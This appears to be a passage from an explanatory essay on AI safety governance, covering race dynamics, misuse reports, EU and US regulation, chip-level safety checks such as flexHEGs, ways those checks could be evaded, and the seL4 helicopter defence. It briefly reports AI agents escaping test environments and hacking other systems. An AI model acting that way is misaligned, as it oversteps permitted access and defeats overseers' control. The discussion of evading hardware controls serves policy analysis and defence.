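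Also on November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a way out of the race. As The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they want laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. In the two-laboratory example, such an agreement would benefit both sides by raising each one's result from 12 to 50.

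Each builder would still gain by secretly breaking the agreement, so it needs a measurement that outsiders can trust. OpenAI suggested measuring how well a model predicts text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan offered to collaborate but argued that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. The agreement also wouldn't bind any builder who didn't sign it.

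### Twenty builders with a small chance each

Suppose 20 independent actors can build a powerful system, and each has a 5% chance of going ahead unsafely. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

With 5 actors it would be 23%, and with 100 it would be more than 99%. This is why the falling price of an ability matters so much for premise 3. Lowering the total for 20 actors to 5% would require cutting each actor's chance to about 0.26%, roughly a twentieth of what it was.

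The 5% is invented, and real builders' choices are not independent. Suppose that there is a 90% chance of a calm period, in which each actor has a 1% chance of going ahead unsafely, and a 10% chance of a race, in which each has a 41% chance. The average for each actor is still 5%, but the totals change:

| How the 20 choices are related | At least one goes ahead | Five or more go ahead |
|---|---|---|
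| Independent | 64% | 0.3% |
| Calm period or race | 26% | 10% |
| All make the same choice | 5% | 5% |

If builders' decisions are correlated, it is more likely that everyone holds back, so a critic of premise 3 can fairly say that the 64% is too high. But correlation also makes it more likely that many builders go ahead together, and several unguaranteed systems at once may be worse than one.

None of these actors needs to mean harm. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg imagine scientists who have accidentally created a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most think publishing the discovery is too risky. One disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon everyone knows. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for all of them, and that member has probably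 overestimated the benefits.

The 5% can come from such errors. Suppose that releasing a system would be harmful, with a true value of −1.645, and that 20 well-meaning builders each estimate this value independently, with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 1. A builder who releases the system whenever the estimate is above zero has a 5% chance of releasing it. The chance that at least one of the 20 does so is again 64%.

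Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose that each member give weight to the others' judgement. If the 20 builders averaged their estimates before anyone acted, the standard deviation would shrink to about 0.22, and the average would almost never be above zero. A builder that couldn't consult the others could instead release only if its own estimate was above about 1.15. That would bring the total chance down to 5%. Neither remedy would correct an error that all the builders share, such as a flaw in a world model they all use, or influence a builder that wants to do harm.

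### Evidence about people who mean harm

Many people already use AI for harmful ends. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), as summarised in The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. These include cyberattacks, state surveillance, work on conventional weapons and biological research, with links to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen. The broadcaster WDBO reports that one request sought help making a virus more harmful. According to AsiaOne, the New York Times reported in December 2026 that hackers tied to China were suspected of using an AI tool called Artex to get into sensitive CIA and FBI networks. China generally denies such allegations, and Reuters could not verify the story, according to The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*.

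Most of these cases involve misuse of systems that other people built, and using Claude to spy doesn't show that someone wants to build a rival to it. Spies and thieves generally want information or money, which would be no use to them after a worldwide catastrophe. The cases therefore don't establish that a Dr. Evil is at work.

They do make it hard to believe that such people would be stopped by the lack of a safety proof. Anthropic could catch its customers because they used its servers, but it would not have seen someone who ran an open-weight model at home. Researchers used one such model, GLM-5.3, to turn Firefox security fixes that users had not yet received into working attacks for about $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

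Overall, the evidence supports premise 3, mainly because some builders are careless or hurried, and there will probably be more of them as powerful AI gets cheaper to build. The best hope of making the premise false is to change what builders gain by proceeding without a guarantee.

### Cheaper guarantees, buyers and insurers

Dalrymple and colleagues expect models and specifications to be reused, which could make guarantees much cheaper. Suppose a good model of a DNA synthesiser and a specification for it cost $200 million to develop, and checking each controller against them costs $1 million. A single builder would pay $201 million, but 20 builders who shared the development cost would pay $11 million each. A laboratory racing its competitors would still avoid the check if it took months.

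Buyers such as hospitals and electricity grid operators could also insist on a guarantee, as could their insurers. Suppose an accident would cost the insurer $1 billion. If the builder can prove that the chance of an accident is at most 0.1% a year, the insurer's expected payout is at most $1 million a year. Without a proof, an insurer that feared a 5% chance would have to charge at least $50 million a year. The builder could save money by paying for the proof, provided that the insurer trusted the world model.

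Pressure from insurers and buyers to provide a guarantee should work well for ordinary accidents, but it fails for the largest ones, because no insurer could pay for a pandemic that killed millions of people. A laboratory that uses its system only for its own research has no buyer to satisfy, and a group that downloads free model weights is unlikely to buy insurance.

### What the law can compel, and from whom

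The law can influence builders who ignore their customers. In the two-laboratory example, a laboratory gains at most 32 units by skipping verification, so a fine of 33 units would make both verify if offenders were always caught. If regulators caught only half of them, the fine would have to be twice as large.

The European Union's AI Act goes some way towards this. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of the most capable models have to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. The Act does not require a mathematical proof, though a provider could offer one as evidence. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined at most €1.5 billion, which may be less than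 it would gain by being first to build powerful AI. Losing access to the European market would be a stronger threat.

The Act presumes that a model belongs to the most regulated class if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can add models below that threshold, but it has to notice them first. By Epoch AI's estimates, training took 6.6 × 10^25 operations for GPT-5 and only 5.8 × 10^24 for Kimi K2.5, so within six months of GPT-5, a model of nearly equal ability fell below the threshold. A fixed threshold will miss more such models each year if training efficiency keeps improving.

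The Act also exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes, and some models that developers use only for research. The research exemption matters because dangerous systems may do harm before release. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Bloomberg reported in December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies, according to Reuters. But some lawyers argue that the exemption covers such testing, as The Next Web noted in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

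American arrangements are formally voluntary. A June 2026 executive order called for a framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, but it disclaimed any licensing requirement. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats this as licensing in practice. The government has shown that it can stop a release, but it hasn't shown that it would require a proof of safety before allowing one.

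It can do this to a closed model because the developer controls every copy. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the framework doesn't cover open models so far. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) says that Washington debated a ban on open weights and decided against it. A ban would come too late for models people have already downloaded, since nobody can recall those copies.

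Governments could go further. Guest and colleagues suggest licences that would let a regulator block a release that is riskier than society will accept. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes that the largest developers test for a defined set of catastrophic risks, publish the results and answer to an agency that can act on them. A legislature could also require a proved bound on risk wherever engineers know how to obtain one.

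How much this would help depends on the builders it doesn't cover. Suppose a law covers 15 of the 20 actors and cuts each one's chance of going ahead unsafely from 5% to 0.5%, while the other five stay at 5%. If their choices are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 goes ahead unsafely falls from 64% to 28%. If the five outside the law have a 20% chance each, it falls only from 85% to 70%. The builders who are hardest to reach may well be the more dangerous ones. In a statement on open-weight models, Anthropic suggests that the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret for its army and security services. No European or American licence would apply to such a model.

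## Hardware that runs only software proved safe

Laws and insurers can only change what a builder gains by building AI without a guarantee. Tegmark, Omohundro and Russell would like to remove that option by making every powerful chip run only software that has a safety proof. Premise 2, that people can build powerful AI without a guarantee, would then be false.

### Proof-carrying code

The idea began as a way to run a stranger's program safely. In 1997 the computer scientist George Necula described proof-carrying code, which is software delivered with a machine-checkable proof that running it meets a stated specification. It works in three steps:

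1. The consumer, whose machine will run the program, publishes a safety policy, which is a set of formal rules that every program must obey.
2. The producer, who wrote the program, finds a proof that it obeys the policy and sends the program and proof together.
3. The consumer's machine works out from the program itself what has to be true for it to obey the policy. It checks that the proof establishes exactly this, and only then runs the program.

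Suppose a company lets customers add small programs to its server but allows them to read only memory cells 0 to 99. One customer's program takes a whole number i from a user and reads cell i only after checking that 0 ≤ i < 100. The server finds the instruction that reads memory and writes down the condition for allowing it: if 0 ≤ i < 100, then cell i is one of cells 0 to 99. The proof attached to the program establishes this, so the server runs the program.

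Suppose someone deletes the test on i while the program is on its way. The server then derives a new condition, that every number a user could enter lies between 0 and 99. That condition is false, so the old proof doesn't fit it and nobody can supply a new one. If someone changes only the wording of a message to the user, the program might still pass, and it would still obey the policy.

The server doesn't need to check who the producer is or whether it is trustworthy. It also doesn't need to monitor the program's memory reads as it runs, because the proof covers every input.

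In Necula's arrangement, the consumer wants to be protected. Dr. Evil would be his own consumer, and he could publish a policy that allows everything or skip the check. To stop him, the check has to work even when the machine's owner tries to defeat it, and he may have physical access to the machine for years.

### Contracts that hardware enforces

Tegmark and Omohundro therefore put the check into the hardware. In their provably compliant hardware, a secure component checks that a formal rule, called a "provable contract", is met before the machine acts. They present this as a generalisation of blockchain smart contracts, programs that carry out a transaction automatically when certain conditions hold. The machine could not take an action that its contract forbids, whereas a person can break an ordinary contract and may then end up in court.

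For a GPU, the type of chip that does most AI computing, the contract might require every program to come with a proof, with stricter requirements for riskier programs. The secure component would check the proof against the specification before letting the main processor start. An operating system that had passed this check could impose further rules on the programs it runs. Tegmark and Omohundro compare such rules to laws of physics because software could not get around them, just as an engineer cannot build a perpetual motion machine.

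People will need to change the rules as AI changes. Tegmark and Omohundro propose "meta-contracts", which govern how anyone may create or modify a contract. One could define a voting procedure, and another could require every contract to obey local law. The highest-level meta-contracts might encode basic human values. Engineers know how to formalise a vote count, but formalising human values would take something like the level 7 specification described by Dalrymple and colleagues.

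The secure component also needs protection from its owner. It would hold secret cryptographic keys that prove its identity to other machines, and sensors would check for signs of intrusion such as changes in temperature, pressure or electric fields. If they detected tampering, the component would delete the keys, and the chip could no longer pass as compliant. Tegmark and Omohundro point to existing products with some of these features, such as the Secure Enclave in Apple's devices. They want a proof that the sensors detect every physically possible attack, but list this as an open problem. They also suggest fuses that would disable the hardware, but admit that an attacker could then shut down a hospital's computers by setting off the sensors on purpose.

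Tegmark and Omohundro expect that powerful deployed systems will generally not be neural networks, a prediction they call controversial. The inside of a language model looks too messy to verify. Instead, networks would discover the algorithms and verified code would run them, as in Tegmark's later plan for vericoding. If a network couldn't explain its own methods, a second AI system could extract those methods by examining the network's internal workings. They expect no loss of performance, because they think the great advantage of neural networks is in learning, not in running what they have learned.

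This plan needs an exception for the networks that make the discoveries, because somebody has to train and run them and they have not been proved safe. Their chips would need a contract that permits unproved networks in confinement, perhaps with a verified filter on everything that leaves the building. The laboratories with these chips could build what the hardware stops everyone else from building, so the plan still assumes that they are good actors or that someone watches them closely.

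### Why check at the chip

Russell made a similar proposal to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, he suggested requiring computer hardware to check each program before running it. He said that no technical method of making AI safe addresses bad actors who deliberately deploy unsafe systems, and he thought it essentially impossible to police the spread of software, which anyone can copy in seconds. Hardware is easier to police because only a very small number of companies can make the most advanced chips, in factories that cost tens of billions of dollars.

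At first the hardware might only check for a cryptographic signature from an authorised producer, as many web browsers already do. Later, each program would come with its own proof of safety. Russell describes this as a switch from machines that run anything not known to be malicious to machines that run only software known to be safe. He calls the switch a huge task for governments, industry and users, but thinks software companies could speed it up by releasing new versions that run only on the new machines. That would encourage ordinary customers to switch, but it would have little effect on someone who is happy with older software and an open-weight model.

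Signatures and proofs protect against different things. A signature shows who approved a program, and a chip can check the signature on a neural network even if nobody understands the network. But someone has to decide what to sign, and anyone who steals the signing key can approve anything. A proof removes the need for what Russell calls "cumbersome and potentially restrictive licensing authorities", although somebody still has to write the specification.

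In the same testimony, Russell says that nobody knows how to write a useful safety criterion that would prohibit exactly the systems that threaten humanity's existence. Without one, a chip would have a proof checker but no adequate specification to check software against. That December, Russell nevertheless told the Senate that the hardware proposal, which he presented as a direction for research, was meant to stop the deployment of unsafe AI "either accidentally or deliberately".

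### A supervisor for every chip

ARIA, the agency behind the Safeguarded AI programme, commissioned the most detailed design so far, a three-part study of "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", or flexHEGs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives the overview. Ammann and Dalrymple are among the co-authors.

Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, simpler "guarantee processor". All data and instructions to and from the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could record, encrypt or block them. If someone tampered with the enclosure, it would erase the secrets on both processors and might blow many microscopic fuses to permanently disable the AI chip. The guarantee processor could require a software update about every three months and stop the AI chip if none arrived. Petrie and colleagues want the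 whole design to be public so that rival states could inspect it.

The guarantee processor could help its owner prove something to an outsider (verification) or block any work that breaks a set of rules (enforcement).

Verification relies on signed receipts. Suppose three clusters of chips contribute 2, 3 and 4 × 10^24 operations to training a model. Each cluster's guarantee processors issue a receipt for their share, and another processor adds the shares to get a total of 9 × 10^24. The developer can then show an inspector a single signed statement that training took less than 10^25 operations, without revealing anything else about the model.

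Receipts can also show that something did not happen. Suppose a data centre can perform 10^25 operations a month, and its receipts account for 9.9 × 10^24 operations of weather forecasting and idle time. That leaves at most 10^23 operations for any secret training run.

Location checks rely on the speed of light. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a chip responds to a trusted server within 10 milliseconds, it is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. The owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying the response, but not closer. The server identifies the chip by its secret key, so the check is reliable only if that key stays secret.

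FlexHEGs could help most against people who steal a model's weights. A developer could encrypt the model so that only approved chips can decrypt it, and those chips could be designed to run it only with its verifier and other safeguards in place. Someone who copied the file would be unable to use it. Thieves are one kind of builder who breaks the good-actor assumption, and hardware could stop them without anyone having to define safety.

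Dalrymple's original idea was closer to that of Tegmark and Omohundro. Each device would automatically enforce rules that many countries had agreed on. It would have no bugs, resist all tampering and never need to report to any authority, so nobody would have to know who owned it. In an appendix, Petrie and colleagues conclude that key parts of this are probably infeasible, at least at first. A chip can't observe malicious intent. For instance, an engineer who wants to repair a system and a criminal who wants to break into it could run the same computation to search for security holes. Many safety properties of leading AI systems are also too hard to define for a device to check while someone is trying to fool it.

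### What exists and what nobody can write

By late 2026, chip makers and legislators had acted only on the simplest of these checks.

| Check | What it can establish | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Roughly where a chip is | In use |
| Attestation | Which chip and which software are running | Available in some secure processors |
| Usage limits | How much work a chip may do, or with how many others | Designs for the near term |
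| Proof of safety | That a program meets a safety specification | Feasible for some ordinary software, but not for a frontier model |

On November 30, NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, announced that it will require cloud companies outside the US that rent out its chips to use Fleet Intelligence. Customers can use this tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. It covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs at the time. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the requirement was a shift from NVIDIA's earlier opposition to tighter controls.

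In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements in a proposed Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, later said NVIDIA staff had privately told him they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, but the company's November announcement makes his account easier to believe.

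The Chip Security Act aims to stop smugglers from taking advanced chips to China. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that companies export or move within a foreign country. The mechanism could be a location signal or a periodic inspection. Rehman, who has no legal training, sensibly objects that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, since an owner who knows the date can move chips beforehand.

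The Chip Security Act's prospects improved quickly in December. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution thought Congress could attach such measures to the annual defence bill, which the president would find hard to veto. Five days later the House version of the defence bill included the Act, and Bloomberg reported that Congress was on track to pass it within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026).

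Even a perfect location check would do little about premise 2, because it wouldn't show what a chip is running. Dr. Evil could rent a building in an approved country and pass every check, and the requirement that Rehman quotes doesn't apply to chips that stay in the United States. *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's CSET, concludes that even against smuggling, a system of location signals has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. It also concludes that the system is affordable and would give investigators useful leads, and it recommends physical inspections to follow them up.

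*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes flexHEGs as conceptual and recommends pursuing two simpler usage limits in parallel. With offline licensing, a chip does a limited amount of work and then needs a new licence. With fixed sets, a chip can exchange data at high speed only with a small group of others, which makes it hard to assemble thousands of chips for a large training run. Both would restrict safe builders as much as unsafe ones, because they limit the amount of computing regardless of whether the software is safe.

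To tell safe builders from unsafe ones, the chip would need a proof of safety, and nobody can write one for a frontier model.

Deciding which programs should need a proof is also hard. A builder can evade a rule that covers only AI by disguising a training run as a weather simulation, but a rule that covers every program requires proofs from weather forecasters too. The forecasters could probably prove something modest, such as that their program reads its own data and writes only to its own files. But a training run for a dangerous model could satisfy the same specification, since it only reads data and writes a file of parameters, and the harm comes later, when someone uses that file.

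A more practical rule would allow large neural networks to run only inside a verified framework like Moon and Varshney's. But the chip would still have to recognise a large neural network that its owner was trying to hide, and a person could still read the network's advice and follow it.

### How many unrestricted chips are enough

Even if every new chip ran only software proved safe, some older chips would not have this restriction. A builder with enough of them could still run an AI that had not been proved safe.

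Take a training run of 10^26 operations, somewhat more than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. Assume that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40% of the peak speed of the H100, a chip that NVIDIA introduced in 2022. The run then takes

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds.

A day has 86,400 seconds, so this is about 2.9 million chip-days. A builder with 30,000 unrestricted chips would finish in about 96 days.

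If better algorithms cut the computation to a third, the run would take about 960,000 chip-days. The same builder would finish in 32 days, or someone with only 10,000 chips could do it in 96 days. At Epoch AI's estimated rate of algorithmic improvement, tenfold a year, a threefold gain takes less than six months.

| Efficiency gain | Chip-days needed | Chips for a 96-day run | Days with 30,000 chips |
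|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 million | 30,000 | 96 |
| 3 times | 960,000 | 10,000 | 32 |
| 10 times | 290,000 | 3,000 | 10 |
| 100 times | 29,000 | 300 | 1 |

The system therefore has to cover a very high share of chips. Suppose, for illustration, that the world has 10 million chips of this kind. If the system covers 99% of them, the other 100,000 could complete the original run in 29 days. To leave fewer than 30,000 outside, it has to cover more than 99.7%. After a tenfold efficiency gain, it has to cover more than 99.97%.

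These figures are too pessimistic in one way. The uncovered chips would belong to many owners in many places, and a large training run needs chips that are close together with fast connections. Each chip also draws about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, so 30,000 chips draw about 42 megawatts, which is hard to hide from an electricity company or a satellite. But a site with 3,000 chips draws about 4 megawatts and would look much like any other industrial building.

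In another way, the figures are too optimistic, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it. A single server may be enough to run one copy of an open-weight model. Encryption could keep future models on approved chips, but it can't restrict models that people have already downloaded.

Petrie and colleagues accept that their system could govern only the most computing-intensive part of AI. They write that motivated actors will always be able to find some chips outside it, and leave those actors to intelligence agencies. Hardware checks would therefore only delay these actors. Suppose a check prevented anyone from training a certain model until 300 unrestricted chips were enough. If the number of chips needed fell tenfold each year, that would happen two years after the model first needed 30,000. Defenders could do a lot in two years, but premise 2 would then be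 true again.

### Chips already sold

Millions of AI chips are already in use without any such check, and nobody can recall them all. Their share of the world's computing will shrink as companies buy newer ones, but a builder cares about how many are left. Suppose there are 10 million unrestricted chips when the rule takes effect and a tenth of them wear out each year. After five years 5.9 million remain, enough for nearly 200 clusters of 30,000, and better algorithms let each chip do more than before.

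Engineers could add checks to some of these chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers retrofitting hardware and changing firmware, the built-in software that controls a device, as well as designing new chips. Petrie and colleagues also suggest seals and cameras for machines that are already installed. These measures need the owner's consent or a visit from an inspector. They could work well for the large cloud companies, which a government can find and which have a lot to lose, but they would do nothing about chips whose owners are in hiding.

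### Rival manufacturers

Russell's argument depends on there being few chip makers. But if the leading companies sold only restricted chips, some customers would pay more for unrestricted ones, and a rival would have a reason to make them. The rival's chips wouldn't have to be as good. If they ran at a quarter of the speed, the original training run would need 120,000 chips instead of 30,000 to finish in 96 days. This would be expensive, but a state could afford it. Export controls on chip-making machines, which Congress is also considering, could slow a rival down.

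A rival state may also have political reasons to make its own chips. Petrie and colleagues point out that any state able to produce chips could gradually leave an agreement by making ordinary ones again. They calculate that an agreement would be stable if a state that broke it had at most a 75% chance of winning the resulting race, the race carried at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and winning was worth no more than about 1.5 times as much as keeping the existing balance of power.

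A simple calculation gives much the same limits. Suppose the agreement is worth 1 to a state, winning the race is worth 1.5, and losing or a catastrophe is worth nothing. With a 90% chance of avoiding a catastrophe and a 75% chance of winning, breaking the agreement is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, so the state would gain almost nothing. If other countries were slow to notice and its chance of winning rose to 90%, breaking the agreement would be worth about 1.2. Stability therefore depends on detecting a new chip factory early. Chip factories are easier to detect because they are large and take years to build, but a state could also divert part of the output of a known factory.

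All these numbers depend on governments thinking that racing is dangerous. A government that put the chance of catastrophe at 1% would gain by breaking the agreement even at the 75% limit, since 0.99 × 0.75 × 1.5 is about 1.11.

### Attacks on the hardware itself

The owner of a chip has physical access to it, unlike an attacker on the internet, and can spend months trying to break into it in a laboratory. Petrie and colleagues say the enclosure would have to resist even a determined state. They are confident that some version of the design is feasible, but expect early versions to rely on locks, seals, sensors and cameras, which would not stop a state for long.

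The enclosure may not have to be perfect, though. If every chip has its own keys, and defeating one enclosure doesn't help with the next, the builder in the original example has to succeed 30,000 times. At one day of expert work per chip, this would take 100 experts 300 days, and each failure would destroy a chip. The labor and lost chips would discourage a criminal group more than a state.

This defence fails if an attacker finds a flaw that all the chips share. For example, a bug in the guarantee processor's software might let one team write and publish a program that unlocks every chip of that model. Formal verification is a good remedy because the guarantee processor is small and its task is easy to state. Engineers can already verify systems of this kind, but not the AI that the processor supervises.

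An attacker could also use the tamper response to disable computers. To prevent someone from shutting down a country's computers remotely, Petrie and colleagues keep the sensors and the erasing mechanism separate from the guarantee processor, so that no outside message can trigger them, though an intruder inside the building still could. The rule that a chip stops working if it doesn't receive regular updates is a bigger weakness, because anyone who interrupted the updates for long enough could stop every chip that depended on them.

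### Whether the proof describes this machine

A proof about a chip covers only its design. The chip delivered to a data centre may differ from that design because of a manufacturing fault, or because someone at the factory secretly added a flaw that is active only in rare circumstances. Necula's server avoids this problem for software by deriving the condition to be proved from the program it is about to run, but nobody can derive a condition from a piece of silicon in the same way.

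Tegmark and Omohundro list several research problems under this heading. Engineers would have to work out how far a physical device can depart from its mathematical description, and turn that into limits on what the device might do. They would also have to secure the factories, track each chip after it is made, and design chips that are easy to inspect. Rowhammer, where a program changes memory that it never wrote to, shows why the first problem matters. A proof checker with no bugs could still give the wrong answer on a chip with that weakness.

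Dickson was largely right to expect that people would have to keep inspecting the machines. Ammann had hoped to rely on cryptography and tamper-resistant hardware, but Petrie and colleagues, including Ammann, say that early versions will probably need occasional physical inspections in practice, because nobody should trust the hardware fully until it has been widely used. Inspections require a register of who owns each chip and where it is, so owners would lose some privacy.

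Petrie and colleagues suggest that inspectors take a sample of chips, rather than examining every one, and destroy them to check that they match the published design. Suppose a manufacturer secretly left 30,000 out of 10 million chips unrestricted, or 0.3%. If inspectors took 1,000 at random, they would have a 95% chance of picking at least one unrestricted chip. At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, the test would cost $30 million, which is cheap for an international agreement. It works only if inspectors can recognise an altered chip when they take it apart, and if they choose the samples themselves from all the chips produced, including any the factory left out of its records.

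### Who controls the rules

In the flexHEG design, either a chip's owner or a group of states could control the chip's rules. If a group controlled them, changes would take effect only if enough of its members signed. If the owner controlled them, Dr. Evil could exempt himself by setting his own rules, so only some form of outside control can make premise 2 false.

Requiring many signatures makes it harder for one state to grant itself an exemption, but also harder to fix mistakes. If a change needs four signatures out of five, any two states can block a dangerous new rule or an urgent repair. Petrie and colleagues could give security repairs a lower threshold, but then someone would have to decide what counts as a repair.

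Tegmark and Omohundro's meta-contracts are supposed to limit future changes. Petrie and colleagues doubt that early versions could do this. Doing so would require a formal language for rules, exact definitions of forbidden additions such as a "backdoor", and a permanent layer of software that has to be right the first time. They add that those with power over the rules may not want to limit their own power.

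Petrie and colleagues also consider using the devices only for verification. This would give governments much less power to abuse, and they think it may be more acceptable to states that guard their sovereignty. But it wouldn't physically stop anyone from running unproved AI. A terrorist group would never volunteer proof of what it was running, and a laboratory in a race might decide that getting ahead was worth being caught. Only enforcement would make unproved AI impossible to run, but it also requires the most trust in whoever writes the rules.

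### From many builders to a few chip makers

If the hardware worked, it would replace the good-actor assumption with a similar one about chip makers and governments. The four conditions apply to a chip maker almost unchanged. It has to put the check into every powerful chip, use rules that protect other people, manufacture what it designed, and keep the check working for as long as the chip runs.

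This is still an improvement. If each chip maker has a 99% chance of meeting each of the four conditions, the chance that three chip makers meet all of them is 0.99^12, or about 89%, compared with 45% for 20 builders. Governments can also watch three companies with enormous factories much more closely than they can watch everyone with a computer and a downloaded model. But one failure would do more damage, because a chip maker that broke the assumption would supply unrestricted hardware to many builders.

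This scheme can't restrain the hostile state without its cooperation, because that state may make its own chips, have a vote on the rules, or both. Hardware checks are more promising against the careless imitator, the thief and a Dr. Evil without a chip factory, because these people have to use machines that someone else made.

Premise 2 remains true for now. Companies can check where a chip is, and some chips can attest to the software they are running. But no chip on the market requires a proof of safety before it will run an AI system, and nobody could supply such a proof for a frontier model. In the next few years, hardware is unlikely to enforce anything more than limits on the amount of computing. Those limits could delay a builder who has no guarantee of safety, but the delay would shrink as algorithms improve.

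## Protection from AI systems that carry no guarantee

Suppose Dr. Evil gets a powerful AI system despite the laws and the restricted chips. According to Premise 4, such a system can do catastrophic harm even if safe systems exist. How much harm it can do depends on what it can reach and who opposes it. Defenders could prove that the likely targets will withstand an attack, or they could use AI systems that carry a guarantee against those that don't.

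### A pandemic plot, check by check

Tegmark and Omohundro want a check at every stage of their imagined terrorist plot, from designing the virus to spreading it with drones. If the terrorists already have an AI system of their own, some of these checks have failed before the plot begins:

| Check | Protection once the attacker has an unrestricted AI system |
|---|---|
| Design systems produce only designs they can prove safe | None, because the attacker's system has no such rule |
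| Chips run only certified AI programs | None, because the attacker has already got round this |
| DNA synthesisers need a proof of safety to operate | Good, on every machine that has the check |
| Drones need a proof of safety to fly | Little, because a contagious virus can spread without drones |
| Accounts need proof that a human is behind them | Limits the publicity but not the infections |

Protection therefore depends almost entirely on the synthesisers. If the world had 10,000 of them and 99.9% had the check, the other ten would still make whatever their owners asked for.

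A synthesiser also needs something to check. Ammann's test of whether a sequence could help a virus into a human cell would block some useful medicines too, so *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* combines the screening with antibodies, in four steps:

1. Software tags every DNA fragment whose protein might help something enter a human cell.
2. Researchers look for an antibody that neutralises each tagged protein.
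3. If they find one, they store it in a database. If no antibody works, synthesisers refuse to make the fragment.
4. Monitors look for tagged fragments in genetic material collected from the environment. When one turns up, clinics make the matching antibody.

The antibodies would give some protection even against a virus from one of the ten unchecked machines, as long as the virus's proteins were on the list. Ammann calls the result a "civilisational immune system" and accepts that it is too hard for current technology.

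The response would also have to be fast. Suppose the monitors notice a virus after 1,000 infections, and infections double every three days. If clinics need 30 days to distribute the antibody, there will be about a million infections by then. If they need 60 days, there will be about a billion.

### A helicopter under attack

In computer security, verified software has already faced real attackers. In 2013 professional hackers broke into the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly itself. They could have crashed it or sent it anywhere, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*. The hackers worked for DARPA, the US military's research agency, whose HACMS programme was trying to make such vehicles secure.

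The programme's test quadcopter had similar weaknesses. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* describes how hackers got in through the quadcopter's video camera, overwrote the encryption keys that protected its radio link, and flew it back to their own base.

The defence relied on seL4, a verified kernel, which is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart. Ordinary operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per 1,000 lines, so a system with 20 million lines would have at least 20,000 bugs. The seL4 kernel has only about 10,000 lines, and its developers have proved that the code does what its specification requires and that no program running on seL4 can change another's data unless the access policy allows it.

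Engineers divided the helicopter's mission computer into compartments on top of seL4. One compartment held the camera software, which still ran on ordinary Linux and could still have bugs. Another held the encryption keys and was the only route to the computer that flew the aircraft. An intruder in the camera compartment could no longer overwrite the keys, because the system's security policy gave that compartment no access to them.

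According to DARPA's *HACMS*, the hackers then had six weeks to break in and failed. DARPA next gave them full control of the camera compartment, but they could not get out of it, even though they had all the code and documentation. In February 2017 they attacked again while the helicopter was in flight with people on board, as did a virus from an infected USB stick. Some subsystems were compromised, but the helicopter stayed on course, and the test pilots noticed no difference in how it flew. At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2021, DARPA invited hackers to steal a drone protected by seL4, and Heiser reports that nobody succeeded.

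Dijkstra's warning about tests applies here too, since these attacks show only that these particular hackers failed. But the hackers began with the source code and a foothold inside the machine, which few real attackers have. Boeing's engineers did most of the work on an existing aircraft, so defenders can protect some old systems without completely rewriting them.

### What lay outside the proofs

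DARPA's claim that the hackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in the camera compartment is a little too strong. The proofs covered the kernel and much of the code that sets up the compartments, but *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes the step from there to the security of the whole aircraft as informal. Engineers also did not fully verify the compartment with the keys. They wrote its software in a language that rules out certain kinds of crash, but did not prove that it worked correctly. They assumed that nobody could break the encryption, and left radio jamming out of consideration.

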